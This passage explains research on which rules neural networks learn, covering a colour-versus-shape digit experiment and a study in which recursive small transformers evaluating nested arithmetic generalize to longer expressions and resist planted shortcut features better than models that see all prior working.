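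Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because the method uses how fast networks learn each feature to predict which one they will use. But each feature's learning speed was measured separately, so it is informative that these measurements predicted the result when features competed.

The account explains which rule a network will choose, but not whether that rule will predict better. Like other uses of minimum description length, it always favours the simpler of two rules that fit the training data equally well. The switch from colour to shape happened because the colour rule made errors on the training data, so the two rules did not fit equally well, as the strict reading of the thesis requires.

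### When the simpler rule is the one that lasts

The same trade-off can protect a network when the source of its images changes. In another version of the test, Marty and colleagues made the digit's shape match the class in only 85% of images. They split the images into two groups, reversed the meaning of the colours between them, and marked each image's group with a pattern along its edge. A network could then identify the class exactly from colour and pattern together, but only by memorizing 100 patterns.

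With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the patterns, which predict better as long as new images use the same patterns but are useless if the patterns change. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch. Until they switched, the preference for simplicity made the networks somewhat less accurate on images from the original source, but it kept them relying on shape, which would still work on images from a different source.

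*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes a different protection, which is hiding the misleading clue. The researchers trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model saw all the working so far. The recursive model handled each subproblem in a separate context and passed only the answer back. The correct output at each step depended only on the context for that subproblem.

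The paper's guarantee of low error for short rules covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. On other examples, the shortest rule that fits the training data may fail. For example, suppose the task is to recognize strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that lists those two may be shorter than the correct rule, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies.

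A model that is given all the working can learn many shortcuts. The paper proves that if such a model learns a rule shorter than any that uses only the current page, it will give a wrong answer on some page from its own training data when that page appears alone. A model given only the current page can't make this mistake, because once it has learned the right answer for a page, it gives that answer whatever larger problem the page belongs to. This guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of page.

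Both models were nearly perfect on new expressions whose working was no longer than in training. On longer ones, they differed sharply:

| Length of the working, compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Model that sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| more than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The recursive model did worse on the longest problems because some of their individual pages were longer than any it had seen.

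The researchers also planted shortcuts. In one test, an intermediate result always equalled the final answer during training but not afterwards. The model with access to everything fell from 100% accuracy to 7.0%, and it copied the intermediate result 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that result, was still 87.3% accurate. The recursive method requires knowing in advance which information is irrelevant. This is easy for nested arithmetic, where each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, but much harder for photographs of birds.
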